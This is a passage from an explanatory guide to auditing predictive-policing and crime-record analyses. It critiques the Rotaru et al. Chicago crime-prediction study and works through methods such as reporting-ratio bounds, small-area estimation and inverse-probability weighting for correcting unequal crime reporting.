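| Murder | 73% | 67% | 0.92 | 1.09 |
| Rape | 27% | 25% | 0.93 | 1.08 |

The percentages apply only to crimes that police knew about, because the data come from NIBRS, the FBI's incident-based reporting system. Fogliato and colleagues therefore say their arrest rates are probably upper bounds on the rates for all crimes. NIBRS also leaves out reported incidents that police decide are unfounded.

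The reporting ratio of 1.09 from the 2023 follow-up study would reverse the result for rape, but not for robbery or assault. Murder also has a break-even ratio of 1.09, but few murders go unreported. The follow-up also adjusted for the characteristics of each crime. Fogliato and colleagues found that, after this adjustment, accounting for unreported crimes narrowed the gap for robbery, while the gaps for assault were close to zero.

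MacDonald reproduces national figures from the Bureau of Justice Statistics that show how much the choice of denominator can matter. The figures cover robbery, aggravated assault and sexual assault in 2018, and rely on victims' descriptions of the offenders' race.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Share of offenders in all incidents | 43.8% | 35.9% |
| Share of offenders in incidents reported to police | 40.9% | 42.8% |
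| Share of people arrested | 38.7% | 36.1% |

Relative to reported incidents, Black offenders were arrested at 0.89 times the rate of white offenders. The first two rows imply that incidents with Black offenders were reported at 1.28 times the rate of those with white offenders. Relative to all incidents, the arrest ratio is therefore 0.89 × 1.28, or 1.14, which reverses the direction of the disparity. A single year of survey data is too uncertain to show that police were more likely to arrest Black offenders, and victims may misjudge an offender's race or ethnicity. Still, changing which crimes are counted is enough to reverse the disparity, without any unusual assumptions.

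Much of the racial gap in arrest rates in the 16 states comes from differences between police departments. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis, where 89% of the offenders were Black, and in 54% in the Nashville area, where 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a white offender, so combining the departments creates a large racial gap in the state's arrest rates.

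Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust police may be less willing to help investigations. Either could lower arrest rates in places like Memphis. Their data can't separate these explanations from differences in how departments record crime. When they used regression to adjust for the circumstances of each incident, the estimated effect of the offender's race varied with the sample and sometimes reversed direction, so they warn against relying on a single estimate.

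Fogliato and colleagues chose violent crimes because other researchers regard arrests for violence as the least biased measure of offending. Police have less discretion over whether to make an arrest for violence than for minor offences, and earlier research found that the racial mix of people arrested roughly matches victims' descriptions of offenders. Fogliato and colleagues accept that this evidence holds on average, but argue that it doesn't show arrest measures offending equally well for everyone.

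This affects software that learns to predict reoffending from arrests. Suppose one person in Nashville and one in Memphis each commit another assault, and police learn of both. At the rates above, the person in Nashville is about twice as likely to be arrested. The software would learn to rate people like the one in Nashville as higher risk, although both reoffended. If Memphis residents also reported a smaller share of assaults, the difference in arrests per actual assault would be even larger.

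## Judging an audit built on a crime-prediction model: Chicago and seven other cities

An auditor can also use crime-prediction software to test the police. In *Event-level prediction of urban crime reveals a signature of enforcement bias*, Rotaru, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained a model on Chicago's crime records, simulated a rise in crime and looked at how the model's forecasts of arrests changed. Forecast arrests rose in wealthier areas and fell in poorer ones. The researchers concluded that when crime rises, police in Chicago and seven other US cities shift resources from poor neighbourhoods to rich ones.

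### How the model works

The researchers trained the model on Chicago's public crime log for 2014 to 2016 and tested it on records from 2017. They divided the city into tiles about 1,000 feet across and dropped those with recorded crime on fewer than 5% of days, which left 2,205. Each tile has three daily series: violent crime (homicide, assault and battery), property crime (burglary, theft and car theft) and arrests for those crimes. Each series shows only whether any such event was recorded that day, so five arrests count the same as one.

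That makes 6,615 series. For every pair, the researchers tested whether events in one helped to forecast events in the other after a delay of 0 to 60 days. For instance, burglaries in one tile might help to forecast assaults two miles away nine days later. Of about 2.7 billion possible links, they kept the roughly 62 million that reduced uncertainty about the second series by at least 1%. The model combines the links for each tile into a risk score, which in Chicago is for a week ahead.

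Rotaru and colleagues accept that such links don't establish cause and effect. Two tiles might be linked only because reported crime rises in both in warm weather.

### What 90% means

The model's mean AUC was about 0.90 in Chicago, or 0.87 for violent and property crime separately, and between 0.84 and 0.90 in the other cities. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen day with a crime than to a randomly chosen day without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A forecast counted as correct if the log had a crime within one day of the forecast date.

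The University of Chicago's press release, *Algorithm predicts crime a week in advance, but reveals bias*, describes this as "about 90% accuracy". But an AUC of 0.9 is not the share of forecasts that come true, which in Chicago was 43% for property crime and 46% for violent crime, by the study's own figures. The study also gives an accuracy of 93% for property crime, which counts correct forecasts of no crime. Property crime appears on only about 7% of days in the average tile, so a program that never forecast any would also be right 93% of the time.

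A high AUC doesn't rule out reporting bias in the records. The researchers calculated AUC separately for each tile, by comparing that tile's days with one another. If residents of one tile consistently reported half as many crimes as residents of another, the model could still rank the days in both tiles equally well.

### Simulating a rise in crime

To look for bias, Rotaru and colleagues increased recorded violent crime by 10% in the model's input data and, in a separate simulation, did the same for property crime. Forecast arrests fell by about 30% on average across the city. Where they rose, mostly in well-off places, the average increase was 15% in one simulation and 18% in the other. Where they fell, the average decrease was 36% in both.

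A reviewer should be wary of such a large fall. Recorded crime in Chicago rises by much more than 10% between February and August, so if the simulation were right, arrests in poorer neighbourhoods should collapse every summer. Anyone can check this by counting arrests in the public log.

In an earlier version of the work, *Long-range Event-level Prediction and Response Simulation for Urban Crime and Global Terrorism*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2019) explain that they added crimes by picking days without crime at random and changing some of them to days with crime. As they describe it, they left the arrest records unchanged, so the model received extra crimes that had led to no arrests. This alone may have lowered the forecast of arrests, regardless of what police do when crime really rises.

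It is also unclear what the extra records represent. When discussing bias, Li and colleagues treat the extra records as extra crime that puts the police under stress. But they also found that adding property crimes lowered the forecast of violent crime, and took this as support for "broken windows" policing, the idea that acting against minor offences prevents serious ones. That interpretation treats the extra records as the result of police pursuing property crime more aggressively and so recording more of it. More reporting by residents would also add records. The model can't distinguish between these causes because it receives only the records.

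In 2019 the researchers called a shortage of police combined with a preference for wealthy areas "a possible explanation". By 2022 they were arguing that this combination was the cause, although they still had no data on where officers were.

### Economic hardship, not race

The study compares neighbourhoods by economic hardship, so it can't be cited as a test of racial bias. For Chicago, the researchers used the city's hardship index, which combines poverty, unemployment, crowded housing, lack of a school diploma, income per head and the share of residents under 18 or over 64. For the other cities, they used poverty. They say that place and race are often synonymous in large US cities, but they didn't estimate how arrests varied with an area's racial composition. *AI predicts crime with 90 per cent accuracy*, published by the IET, a British engineering institution, nevertheless reported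 that the bias was "associated with race".

A further problem is that the Chicago regression includes the hardship index alongside the six measures the city uses to calculate it. The coefficient on the index is therefore supposed to show the effect of more hardship while poverty, unemployment, income and the other components stay the same, which is close to meaningless. The maps of where forecast arrests rose and fell are better evidence of a link with wealth.

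### Two checks on real records

Rotaru and colleagues checked their simulation against real events by looking at seasonal changes in crime. Between February and the summer months of 2014 to 2017, recorded crime rose by broadly similar percentages in rich and poor parts of Chicago. They report that arrests per recorded crime rose in wealthier communities and fell elsewhere.

This is more persuasive than the simulation because the crimes and arrests are real. But the chart shows how far each group's change differed from the citywide average, so a bar below zero doesn't show that arrests per recorded crime fell. If arrests per recorded crime rose by 10% in rich areas, 2% in poor ones and 4% citywide, the chart would put rich areas at +6 and poor areas at −2.

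The second check tests whether officers move between neighbouring communities. For each of Chicago's 77 community areas, the researchers correlated the daily change in arrests with the next day's change in each poorer neighbouring area, and kept the lowest correlation. This correlation was more strongly negative for wealthy areas. They take this as a sign that arrests in a wealthy area draw police away from the poorer area next door.

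Negative correlations can arise even if no officers move. Suppose a hot Saturday raises arrests from 10 to 15 in both a rich area and the poor area beside it, and both return to 10 on Sunday. Arrests then rise by 5 in the rich area on Saturday and fall by 5 in the poor area the next day.

Keeping only the lowest correlation also favours the researchers' conclusion. A very wealthy area may have six poorer neighbours, while a poor area may have only two. Even if arrests in different areas were unrelated, the lowest of six correlations would usually be further below zero than the lowest of two. Shuffling the dates for each area would show how much of the pattern this selection produces by chance.

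### Which crimes residents report

Rotaru and colleagues say that communities differ in how much they trust the police, which can obscure actual crime rates. To limit the problem, they chose crimes such as homicide, battery, assault, car theft and burglary, which they describe as "much less likely to be optionally reported by residents". They left out drug offences.

The study's property crimes include theft, which the University of Chicago release lists among the crimes "most likely to be reported". That description fits homicide and, to a lesser extent, car theft. But according to the national victim survey, police learned of only 25% of other thefts, 41% of burglaries and 40% of simple assaults in 2024. The survey counts both attacks and threats as assault, while Illinois law generally calls an attack battery and a threat of one assault.

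*Watching the Watchers*, a blog post by one of the study's authors, gives a different reason for the selection. It says the researchers used only events that were serious violent crimes or that officers had not initiated, because heavy policing can make an area's crime rate look higher than it is. That is a sensible way to reduce the influence of patrols on the data. But crimes that officers don't find themselves mostly reach the log because somebody reports them, so the selection makes the data depend more on residents' reporting.

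The seasonal check compares each neighbourhood with its own past, so its reliability depends on whether reporting changes with the seasons, and whether it changes more in some neighbourhoods than in others. A low reporting rate doesn't in itself undermine the check. The check also doesn't depend on whether poor neighbourhoods report more or less than rich ones, which the research on Chicago's 911 calls leaves unsettled.

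### How a seasonal change in reporting could look like bias

In this invented example, crime rises by 30% in both areas, and police make one arrest for every ten actual crimes throughout. The only difference is that residents of the poorer area report a slightly larger share of crimes in summer.

| | Poorer area, winter | Poorer area, summer | Wealthier area, winter | Wealthier area, summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
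| Actual crimes | 100 | 130 | 100 | 130 |
| Reporting rate | 50% | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| Reported crimes | 50 | 71.5 | 50 | 65 |
| Arrests | 10 | 13 | 10 | 13 |
| Arrests per reported crime | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Arrests per actual crime | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Arrests per reported crime fall by 9% in the poorer area and don't change in the wealthier one. On a chart of differences from the average change, the wealthier area would appear about 4.5 points above zero and the poorer area about 4.5 points below. A reader would conclude that police had shifted effort towards the wealthier area, even though they responded to actual crime exactly as before.

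The example works only if the extra reports rarely lead to arrests. Without the rise in reporting, the poorer area would have had 65 reports and 13 arrests in summer. The 6.5 reports added by the rise might be about scuffles in a park that nobody would have bothered to report in winter. If they led to arrests as often as other reports, there would be 14.3 arrests and the ratio of arrests to reports would stay at 0.20.

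Survey evidence suggests that something like this happens with minor violence. Carbone-López and Lauritsen (2013), in *Seasonal Variation in Violent Victimization*, used the NCVS for 1993 to 2008 and found that police were significantly more likely to learn of simple assaults in summer, mainly because of violence involving young people. They found no seasonal change in how often police learned of serious violence.

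Chicago's hardship index counts residents under 18. Other things being equal, a community with more children has a higher hardship score and probably a larger summer increase in reports of youth violence. Arrests per recorded crime could therefore fall more in summer in communities with high hardship scores, even if police treated every community alike. Carbone-López and Lauritsen didn't compare rich and poor neighbourhoods, so this is only a possibility.

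Older data show that the pattern depends on the crime. *The Seasonality of Crime Victimization* (Dodge, 1988) used the same survey for 1973 to 1984 to calculate an index of how much each crime's monthly rate varied over the year. Dodge treats values below 0.33 as little or no seasonality and values of 0.44 or more as high seasonality.

| Crime | Reported to police | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Simple assault | 0.468 | 0.144 |
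| Household theft of $50 or more | 0.725 | 0.478 |
| Burglary by forcible entry | 0.238 | 0.443 |

Reported simple assaults varied far more than unreported ones, which fits the later finding. Household thefts of $50 or more showed a similar difference, so victims may report a larger share of them in the months when they are most common. Unreported burglaries by forcible entry varied more than reported ones. Seasonal changes in reporting could therefore shift the study's results in different directions for different offences, and combining burglary with theft would hide this.

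A rise in the reporting rate from 50% to 55% can't explain a 36% fall in forecast arrests, but it could explain a modest difference in the seasonal check, which is the study's main evidence for trusting the simulation.

### Whether the repeated results help

Rotaru and colleagues acknowledge that biases from unequal reporting and surveillance "almost certainly remain" in their data, and doubt that statistical adjustments can reliably remove them. But they think the effect on their results may be small, because they found the same pattern for violent and property crime, in several years and in other cities.

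Repeating an analysis helps protect against chance, but not against an error that affects every repetition. Most assaults and most burglaries go unreported, so a result that holds for both could still come from differences in reporting. If people are more likely to report minor assaults in summer, the same false pattern will appear every year.

The researchers also note that the model still predicted well in Portland, Oregon, when they used street crimes and all calls for service, which should be more affected by differences in reporting. This shows only that the model can forecast calls. If people call the police at a steady rate, their calls are easy to forecast whether or not they reflect the amount of crime.

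The evidence from the other cities is weaker than the study's abstract suggests, because only Chicago's data included arrests. Elsewhere, the researchers simulated a 5–10% rise in crime and found that the model forecast fewer recorded crimes the following week, particularly in poorer areas. They suggest that police had moved away from those areas, "leading to a smaller number of reported crimes".

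That explanation conflicts with their reason for choosing these offences, which was to limit how much the records depend on officers being present or on residents being willing to call them. If recorded assaults and burglaries fall when police leave, the records must depend on at least one of these.

A fall in recorded crime can also have several causes, even if policing has not changed. Suppose residents of a poor area suffer 100 crimes a week and report 45. If reports then fall to 40, residents may be reporting only 40% of the same 100 crimes, or they may still be reporting 45% and crime may have fallen to about 89 a week.

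Li and colleagues had themselves interpreted a similar result differently in their 2019 simulations of Chicago. Adding crimes of one type lowered the forecast for the other, and adding violent crimes lowered the forecast for violent crime too. They took this as evidence that crime tends to return to a stable level after a disturbance. If they are right, a drop in forecast crime after a simulated rise reflects how crime normally behaves and isn't evidence of police bias in Los Angeles or Detroit.

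### How people interpreted the finding

The Los Angeles Times' *Researchers use AI to predict crime, biased policing in major U.S. cities* (2022) reported that the study revealed "inferior police protection in poorer neighborhoods" in eight cities, including Los Angeles. The study had no arrest data for Los Angeles, so it couldn't have measured police protection there. BBC Science Focus' *An algorithm can predict future crimes with 90% accuracy* said the model made its predictions "without falling foul of bias", a claim that contradicts the researchers' caveats.

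Rotaru and colleagues warn of a more harmful misreading, in which people take the results to mean that Black and Latino neighbourhoods need more enforcement. This, they say, could send still more police to areas that already feel over-policed and under-protected. In a commentary on the study, *The promises and perils of crime prediction*, Papachristos (2022) likewise warns that researchers need to take care that such findings don't do more harm than good.

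Ziosi and Pruss (2024), in *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, found that people in Chicago drew opposite conclusions. They interviewed 18 people, mostly from the Chicago area: seven from community organisations, six researchers and five from the public sector, including two police officers. No police department was using the model. Only eight interviewees knew it directly, and many of the answers are therefore about biased algorithms or Chicago policing in general.

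Several researchers and police officers saw bias as a reason to distribute patrols better. A senior academic said that poor communities with high levels of violence were both over-policed and under-policed. One officer rejected the idea of bias, saying that police are in Black and Latino neighbourhoods "because the data says that's where we need to be". An interviewee from an organisation that helps people returning from prison thought nobody should use the software. Others in community organisations wanted to talk about segregation and poverty, collect their own data on police conduct, or spend money on neighbourhoods instead of enforcement.

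Ziosi and Pruss argue that people used the finding to support what they already wanted to do. This is easy because the finding concerns arrests, and more arrests can mean either better protection or harsher treatment. In the study, wealthy areas seem to benefit from a stronger police response. Many interviewees complained that poor areas were "over-policed". An auditor who reports a difference in arrests should therefore say which crimes the arrests were for and whether victims had asked for help.

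The senior academic also said the algorithm was "not particularly convincing" for others with a stake in policing, and admitted to barely understanding how the researchers had reached their conclusion. That is a reasonable objection to an audit, because a city council that can follow a comparison of arrests in February and August still can't check 62 million statistical links.

### Data that could settle the question

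An auditor could run a better test with Chicago's existing public log by repeating the seasonal comparison using only serious violence, since Carbone-López and Lauritsen found no seasonal change in how often police learn of it. If arrests per recorded crime still fell in poorer areas and rose in wealthier ones, a change in reporting would be an unlikely explanation, but it would become the more likely one if the pattern appeared only for minor assaults and thefts. The auditor should publish the number of crimes and arrests in each group of neighbourhoods, as well as the differences from the average.

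An auditor could use the victim survey to check whether poor victims' reporting changes more with the seasons than other victims' does, because interviewers ask in which month each crime happened (Bureau of Justice Statistics). The auditor would need to pool several years of interviews from large cities.

Crime records alone are unlikely to be enough. Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about similar data in *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting*. They used 1.8 million crime records from Mexico City to find areas whose recorded crime has an unusual mix or timing compared with otherwise similar areas. They present the results as a list of places to investigate, because without victim surveys or other independent data they can't tell low crime from low reporting.

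The best way to test the claim that police move from poor areas to rich ones is with data on where officers are. The smartphone data that Chen and colleagues used include Chicago and run from February to November 2017, so they cover the winter and summer months of one year in the seasonal check. An auditor could compare officer hours in rich and poor neighbourhoods in February, June and August. The phones belong to only some of the city's officers, so the comparison would need large groups of neighbourhoods. If poorer areas' share of police time did not change as crime rose, the claim would be wrong. If their share fell, the auditor would still need to check whether emergency calls had shifted in the same way, because officers may have been following the calls.

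## Correcting for unequal reporting, or bounding the error

An auditor who suspects that reporting differs between neighbourhoods can recalculate the result under a range of assumptions about reporting, which takes a few minutes, or try to estimate the number of unreported crimes, which takes a survey and a statistical model. More ambitious methods need more detailed information about reporting, and where that information is unavailable, the auditor has to use an assumption instead.

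### A range of reporting ratios

In the patrol example, area A got 0.92 times as many patrol hours per recorded burglary as area B. Multiplying that figure by the reporting ratio gives the true disparity ratio. Suppose A is mostly Black and B mostly white, and the auditor borrows the national Black-to-white reporting ratio for violent crime. (The calculations use the unrounded figure, 0.916.)

| Survey year | Reporting ratio | 95% interval | Corrected disparity ratio | 95% interval |
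|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.33 | 1.05–1.68 | 1.22 | 0.96–1.54 |
| 2024 | 1.06 | 0.77–1.44 | 0.97 | 0.71–1.32 |
| Average of both | 1.18 | 0.98–1.43 | 1.08 | 0.90–1.31 |

The auditor concludes that A gets 22% more patrol time per burglary than B with the 2023 survey, but 3% less with the 2024 survey. The patrols and the burglaries are the same in both calculations. All the intervals for the corrected ratio include 1, so the auditor should report that the data can't show which area gets more patrol time per burglary.

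A range is more informative when the observed ratio is further from 1. The intervals for 2023 and 2024 together run from 0.77 to 1.68. An observed ratio above 1.30 would stay above 1 after correction by any value in that range, and one below 0.59 would stay below 1.

The national ratio is only a stand-in for the one the auditor needs. It compares individual victims rather than neighbourhoods, and reporting in one city may differ from the national pattern. It also covers violent crime, while the example concerns burglary. The survey's confidence intervals don't account for these differences, so a sensible range for the ratio is wider.

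An auditor with no suitable survey can assume a range of plausible reporting rates. If residents of each area report between 40% and 60% of burglaries, the reporting ratio lies between 0.67 and 1.5, and the true disparity ratio between 0.61 and 1.37. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* applies a more refined version of this idea to police frisks. The researchers estimated each person's risk of carrying a weapon and assumed a limit on the average error in those estimates. They then calculated the smallest and largest disparities possible within that limit, and repeated the calculation with higher limits.

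The range of assumed reporting rates has to let reporting differ between groups. *Exploring the spatiotemporal effects of domestic violence in Puerto Rico* tested under-reporting of 10%, 25% and 40% and found that no coefficient changed sign in any police region. The average coefficient for residents aged 20 to 40 rose from 1.74 to 1.94, 2.32 and 2.90, which is 1.74 divided by 0.9, 0.75 and 0.6, as expected if the same share of cases is missing everywhere. Dividing every count by the same number can't change a coefficient's sign, so a test of that kind will find no sign changes whatever the data.

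Pina Sanchez, Brunton-Smith and Buil-Gil (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Measurement Error in Police Recorded Crime Rates*, introduce rcme, a package for the statistical language R for testing how errors in recorded crime affect regression results. The auditor still has to choose which errors to test. *Surveying Residential Burglaries* argues that there is no basis for assuming that errors in recorded crime are random, and a racial gap in reporting is not random. In the regression described earlier, the auditor can allow for such a gap by adding b log m to the coefficient on race, using several values of m.

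### Dividing by a reporting rate for each area

An auditor who knows each area's reporting rate can divide recorded crime by it to estimate actual crime. That rate is hard to estimate because surveys reach too few victims in any one neighbourhood.

Small-area estimation tries to get round this by combining an area's own survey answers with a prediction based on its characteristics. A model first learns from the whole survey how reporting varies with, for example, age, income and home ownership. It then predicts a rate for each area from census data. The final estimate is a weighted average:

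estimate = w × survey rate + (1 − w) × predicted rate

w = v ÷ (v + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the area's survey rate, and v is the variance of the differences between areas' true rates and the model's predictions. The less reliable the area's survey rate, the more the estimate depends on the prediction.

Suppose interviewers find 20 burglary victims in a group of tracts, and 12 of them reported the crime. The survey rate is 60%, with a standard error of 11 percentage points. The model predicts 48%, and its predictions are typically wrong by 5 points. The weight on the survey rate is 0.17, and the combined estimate is 50%. With 200 victims and the same survey rate, the weight would be 0.68 and the estimate 56%.

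The combined estimate has a smaller standard error (4.5 points with 20 victims), but it can hide the difference an auditor is looking for. If the true reporting rate is 60% and the auditor uses 50%, the corrected crime count is 20% too high. If residents of mostly Black tracts report more for a reason the model leaves out, such as having nobody else to call, the same error could affect every one of those tracts, and averaging over them wouldn't remove it.

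Adding racial composition to the model helps only if the survey contains enough victims in each kind of neighbourhood to estimate its effect. Otherwise, the auditor is again applying an uncertain national figure that now looks like local data.

Surveys also tend to record where victims live, while police files record where crimes happen. *Estimating Crime in Place*, by Cernat, Buil-Gil and colleagues, compared the two approaches using a victim survey of 73 Barcelona neighbourhoods from 2015 to 2020. Estimates based on where the offence took place were about as reliable as those based on victims' homes, but only the former closely matched the distribution of police-recorded crime. This match is a good reason to ask victims where the crime happened, particularly for robbery and assault, though it doesn't prove that the survey is right, since unequal reporting would distort the police records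 too.

Many surveys don't record where a crime happened. *Modelling underreported spatio-temporal crime events*, which tests a way of estimating unreported crime on simulated data, had to assume that crimes happened in the victim's home jurisdiction. The researchers accept that this may be crude. Their method also needs accurate observations of crime as it runs, which they approximate with police visits. That would be circular in an audit of patrols, because police would have to visit an area before the auditor could find out how much crime it had.

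### Weighting each recorded crime

An auditor can estimate a reporting probability for each recorded crime instead of using one rate for an area. Fogliato and colleagues did this in their study of arrests. They used 11,145 single-offender incidents from the national survey to model how the chance of police finding out varied with injuries, weapons, the type of crime, the relationship between victim and offender, and other details. They then counted each crime in police records as 1 divided by the estimated probability for a crime of that kind.

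Suppose the file contains three assaults with reporting probabilities of 80%, 50% and 25%. They represent 1.25, 2 and 4 assaults, or 7.25 in total. Applying the average probability of 52% to all three would give 5.8.

The crimes in police data may differ from those in the survey. Victims knew the offender in about 60% of the aggravated assaults in the survey and 85% of those in the police data. A single reporting rate from the survey would therefore describe a different mix of assaults from the one in the police data.

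The method assumes that two crimes with the same listed details are equally likely to reach the police wherever they happen. Someone auditing neighbourhoods can't assume this, because they need to find out whether people in one place report the same crime more readily than people in another. Fogliato and colleagues cite earlier research with restricted survey data that found reporting varied significantly between neighbourhoods. Their model predicts reporting only moderately well, with an AUC no higher than about 0.7. Many public crime logs also lack details such as injuries and the victim's age, so an auditor may be unable to calculate the weights.

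### When a correction adds error

Uncorrected crime records have an error as large as the true reporting gap. Correcting them replaces that error with the error in the estimated gap. If the estimate is right on average, correcting reduces the typical error only when the logarithm of the true reporting ratio is further from zero than the standard error of its estimate.

For the averaged 2023 and 2024 ratio, that standard error is about 0.10. The correction therefore helps if residents of one area report at more than 1.10 times, or less than 0.91 times, the rate of residents of the other. If the true ratio is closer to 1, the uncorrected figure will usually be more accurate. With the 2024 survey alone, the ratio would have to be above 1.17 or below 0.85 for the correction to help. Any bias in the estimate, such as from using violent crime to correct burglary, widens the range of true ratios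 for which the correction makes the figure less accurate.

Counts of rare, seldom reported crimes are the hardest to correct. Fogliato and colleagues estimate that police learned of 21% of sex offences by Black offenders, with a standard error of 19 percentage points. Within one standard error, the rate could be anywhere from 2% to 40%, so 100 recorded offences could represent between 250 and 5,000 actual offences. A more flexible model produced substantially higher reporting rates for sex offences, but similar results for robbery and assault. An auditor should leave crimes with such uncertain reporting rates out of the corrected total and disclose the omission.

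### Testing a correction in Bogotá

A simulation can test a correction because the researcher creates the crimes and knows how many go unreported. Akpinar and colleagues tested one in their simulation of Bogotá, in which districts with low reporting got too few predicted hot spots. In their forecasting model, which is similar to the one behind PredPol, each crime temporarily raises the predicted risk of more crimes nearby.

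The table shows the least actual crime a square needed, on average, for the model to select it as a hot spot when trained on reported crimes. The simulation used one-fortieth of the population, so only the comparison between districts is meaningful. When the model was trained on all crimes, including unreported ones, the figure was about 0.5 in every district that regularly had hot spots.

| District | Residents victimised in half a year | Victims who reported | Crimes per day needed |
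|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12% | 15% | 0.73 |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 0.27 |
| Puente Aranda | 14% | 32% | 0.32 |

The model selected an average of 3.3 too many hot spots a day in Kennedy, out of 50 for the city. In Antonio Nariño, 33% of victims reported the crime. On days when that district had no hot spots, the model selected some there more than three times as often as it did with complete data.

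Akpinar and colleagues divided the forecasts for each district by its reporting rate, which they knew exactly. The number of hot spots was about right in most districts, but the model often chose the wrong squares. In Usaquén, it now selected squares with less crime than it would have with complete data. In Engativá, the amount of crime a square needed to be selected was further from the correct level than before the correction.

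This can happen by chance. Suppose two squares each have four burglaries, and each burglary has a one-in-four chance of being reported. One square might have two reports and the other none. Dividing by 0.25 then gives eight burglaries and zero, when both squares had four. The lower the reporting rate, the more the division magnifies these chance differences. In Usaquén, each reported crime counts as nearly eight. To choose the right squares, police would need a reporting rate for every square, which would take separate surveys in hundreds of places.

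Correcting for unequal reporting works better when an audit compares large groups of neighbourhoods, because the audit needs only the totals, in which chance variations in reporting largely cancel out. But the researchers knew the exact reporting rates, which few auditors will.

They also could not have guessed the reporting rates from income. Usaquén, one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, had the lowest rate. Ciudad Bolívar, which has some of the city's poorest residents, had a rate of 17%, also below the average of 22.7%. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that Usaquén's large share of burglaries and thefts may partly explain its low rate.

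### Feedback from patrols

Unlike the Bogotá simulation, the urn model that Ensign and colleagues built lets patrols affect the data. In that model, an officer who relies only on discovered crime ends up visiting a single region. Resident reports can greatly reduce this error. Ensign and colleagues give an example of two regions with crime rates of 10% and 11%. If reports track crime exactly and count as much as discoveries, their formula implies that the higher-crime region gets 53.6% of visits in the long run, slightly more than its 52.4% share of the crime.

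If reporting is unequal, with residents reporting 60% of crimes in the 10% region and 30% in the 11% region, the same formula sends the officer to the 10% region on 62% of days, although that region has less than half the crime. Reports still prevent the officer from going to only one region, but the split of patrols no longer matches the split of crime.

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction for crimes that officers discover themselves. If an officer spends 90% of days in one region and 10% in the other, the software should discard 90% of the crimes discovered in the first and 10% of those discovered in the second. The remaining crimes then reflect how much crime there is rather than how often the officer visits. In a simulation with two parts of Oakland, the uncorrected model eventually sent every patrol to one of them, while the corrected version settled near the right share, 57%.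 The correction requires the police to mark which crimes officers discovered. It doesn't remove any bias in resident reports, and the researchers warn that it may fail if reports don't track actual crime.

### One reporting rate for all of Baltimore

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* simulates patrols using real crime records. The simulation starts on 1 January 2019 and runs for 300 days, with either 40 or 400 officers. Each day the software assigns officers to neighbourhoods, and the crimes they detect go into the data for the next day's forecast, either alone or together with crimes that residents report. The study compares PredPol's method with two versions of ordinary hot-spot mapping, which sends officers to places with a high density of past crime.

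PredPol's method detected the most crime in seven of the eight settings. In six, it also came closest to giving Black and white neighbourhoods the same share of police relative to their share of crime, although its bias often grew faster than that of hot-spot mapping. Its patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all recorded crime. A finding about the direction of bias may therefore hold only for the offences the software used.

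These results can't show how unequal reporting affects patrols, because the researchers gave every crime in every neighbourhood the same 40% chance of being reported. They calculated that figure from national reporting rates for different crimes.

The simulation also treats the police file as complete. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 crimes, and residents report 60 in one and 30 in the other. The simulation would treat 60 and 30 as the true numbers and keep 40% of each, so giving the first neighbourhood twice as many patrols would count as fair.

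The simulation also greatly overstates how much crime officers discover, which probably exaggerates the feedback. One simulated officer in a neighbourhood detects half of the crimes there, and three detect 87.5%, but real officers discover only a small share of the crimes police know about.

An auditor could make this kind of simulation more useful by giving Black and white neighbourhoods different reporting rates, trying gaps in both directions, and checking whether the result reverses. The rates could also change over time. In *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a simulation of Bolivia, the chance of a report depends partly on trust in institutions and on protection for witnesses. It counts actual and reported crimes separately, so a policy that builds trust can raise the number of reports without appearing to cause crime.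 The strength of such effects is an assumption, so an auditor should test several values.

### Models that estimate reporting themselves

Wu and Frias-Martinez try to learn reporting rates without a survey. Their model has two parts. One predicts actual crime from past recorded crime and from phone data on people's movements. The other predicts each tract's reporting rate from census data. For property crime, it uses only poverty and unemployment. For violent crime, it uses poverty and six other measures, including the shares of residents who were born abroad or speak no English. The model multiplies the two predictions:

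predicted recorded crime = predicted actual crime × predicted reporting rate

During training, the software adjusts its predictions of actual crime and the reporting rate until their product matches police records. It then discards the reporting rate and uses predicted actual crime to forecast hot spots, which are tracts with more predicted crime than the city average.

The same number of recorded crimes can result from different combinations of crime and reporting. Eight recorded burglaries could mean 16 burglaries with 50% reporting or 10 with 80%. The model can separate crime from reporting only because it uses different variables to estimate each. In effect, it assumes that poverty and unemployment affect property crime records only through reporting. If poverty also affects how much crime there is, the model may treat a difference in crime as a difference in reporting.

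The researchers tested it on the last five months of 2020 in four cities. The table compares it with a similar model that ignores under-reporting. The F1 score combines the share of forecast hot spots that were right with the share of actual hot spots that the model forecast, and a perfect score is 1. To assess fairness, the researchers used four measures to compare white residents separately with Black, Hispanic and Asian residents, making 12 comparisons in each city. An improvement means the gap shrank by more than 5%.

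| City | Property: F1 without → with correction | Fairness improved | Violent: F1 without → with correction | Fairness improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 0.405 → 0.386 | 8 of 12 | 0.410 → 0.366 | 11 of 12 |
| Minneapolis | 0.543 → 0.444 | 11 of 12 | 0.331 → 0.287 | 11 of 12 |
| Austin | 0.576 → 0.559 | 7 of 12 | 0.201 → 0.151 | 9 of 12 |
| Chicago | 0.362 → 0.362 | 7 of 12 | 0.286 → 0.215 | 10 of 12 |

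In Chicago, the correction did not reduce measured accuracy for property crime, but it lowered the F1 score for violent crime by a quarter. The F1 scores and most of the fairness measures rely on police records, so they can't show whether the forecasts of actual crime improved.

The researchers report that the correction tended to reduce the share of minority residents living in predicted hot spots. Yet if minority neighbourhoods under-report crime, as the researchers suggest, a correction should usually raise the forecasts there. The model may have estimated that those neighbourhoods report more than others, or attributed some of their crime to reporting. An auditor should compare the estimated reporting rates with survey data before accepting the correction.

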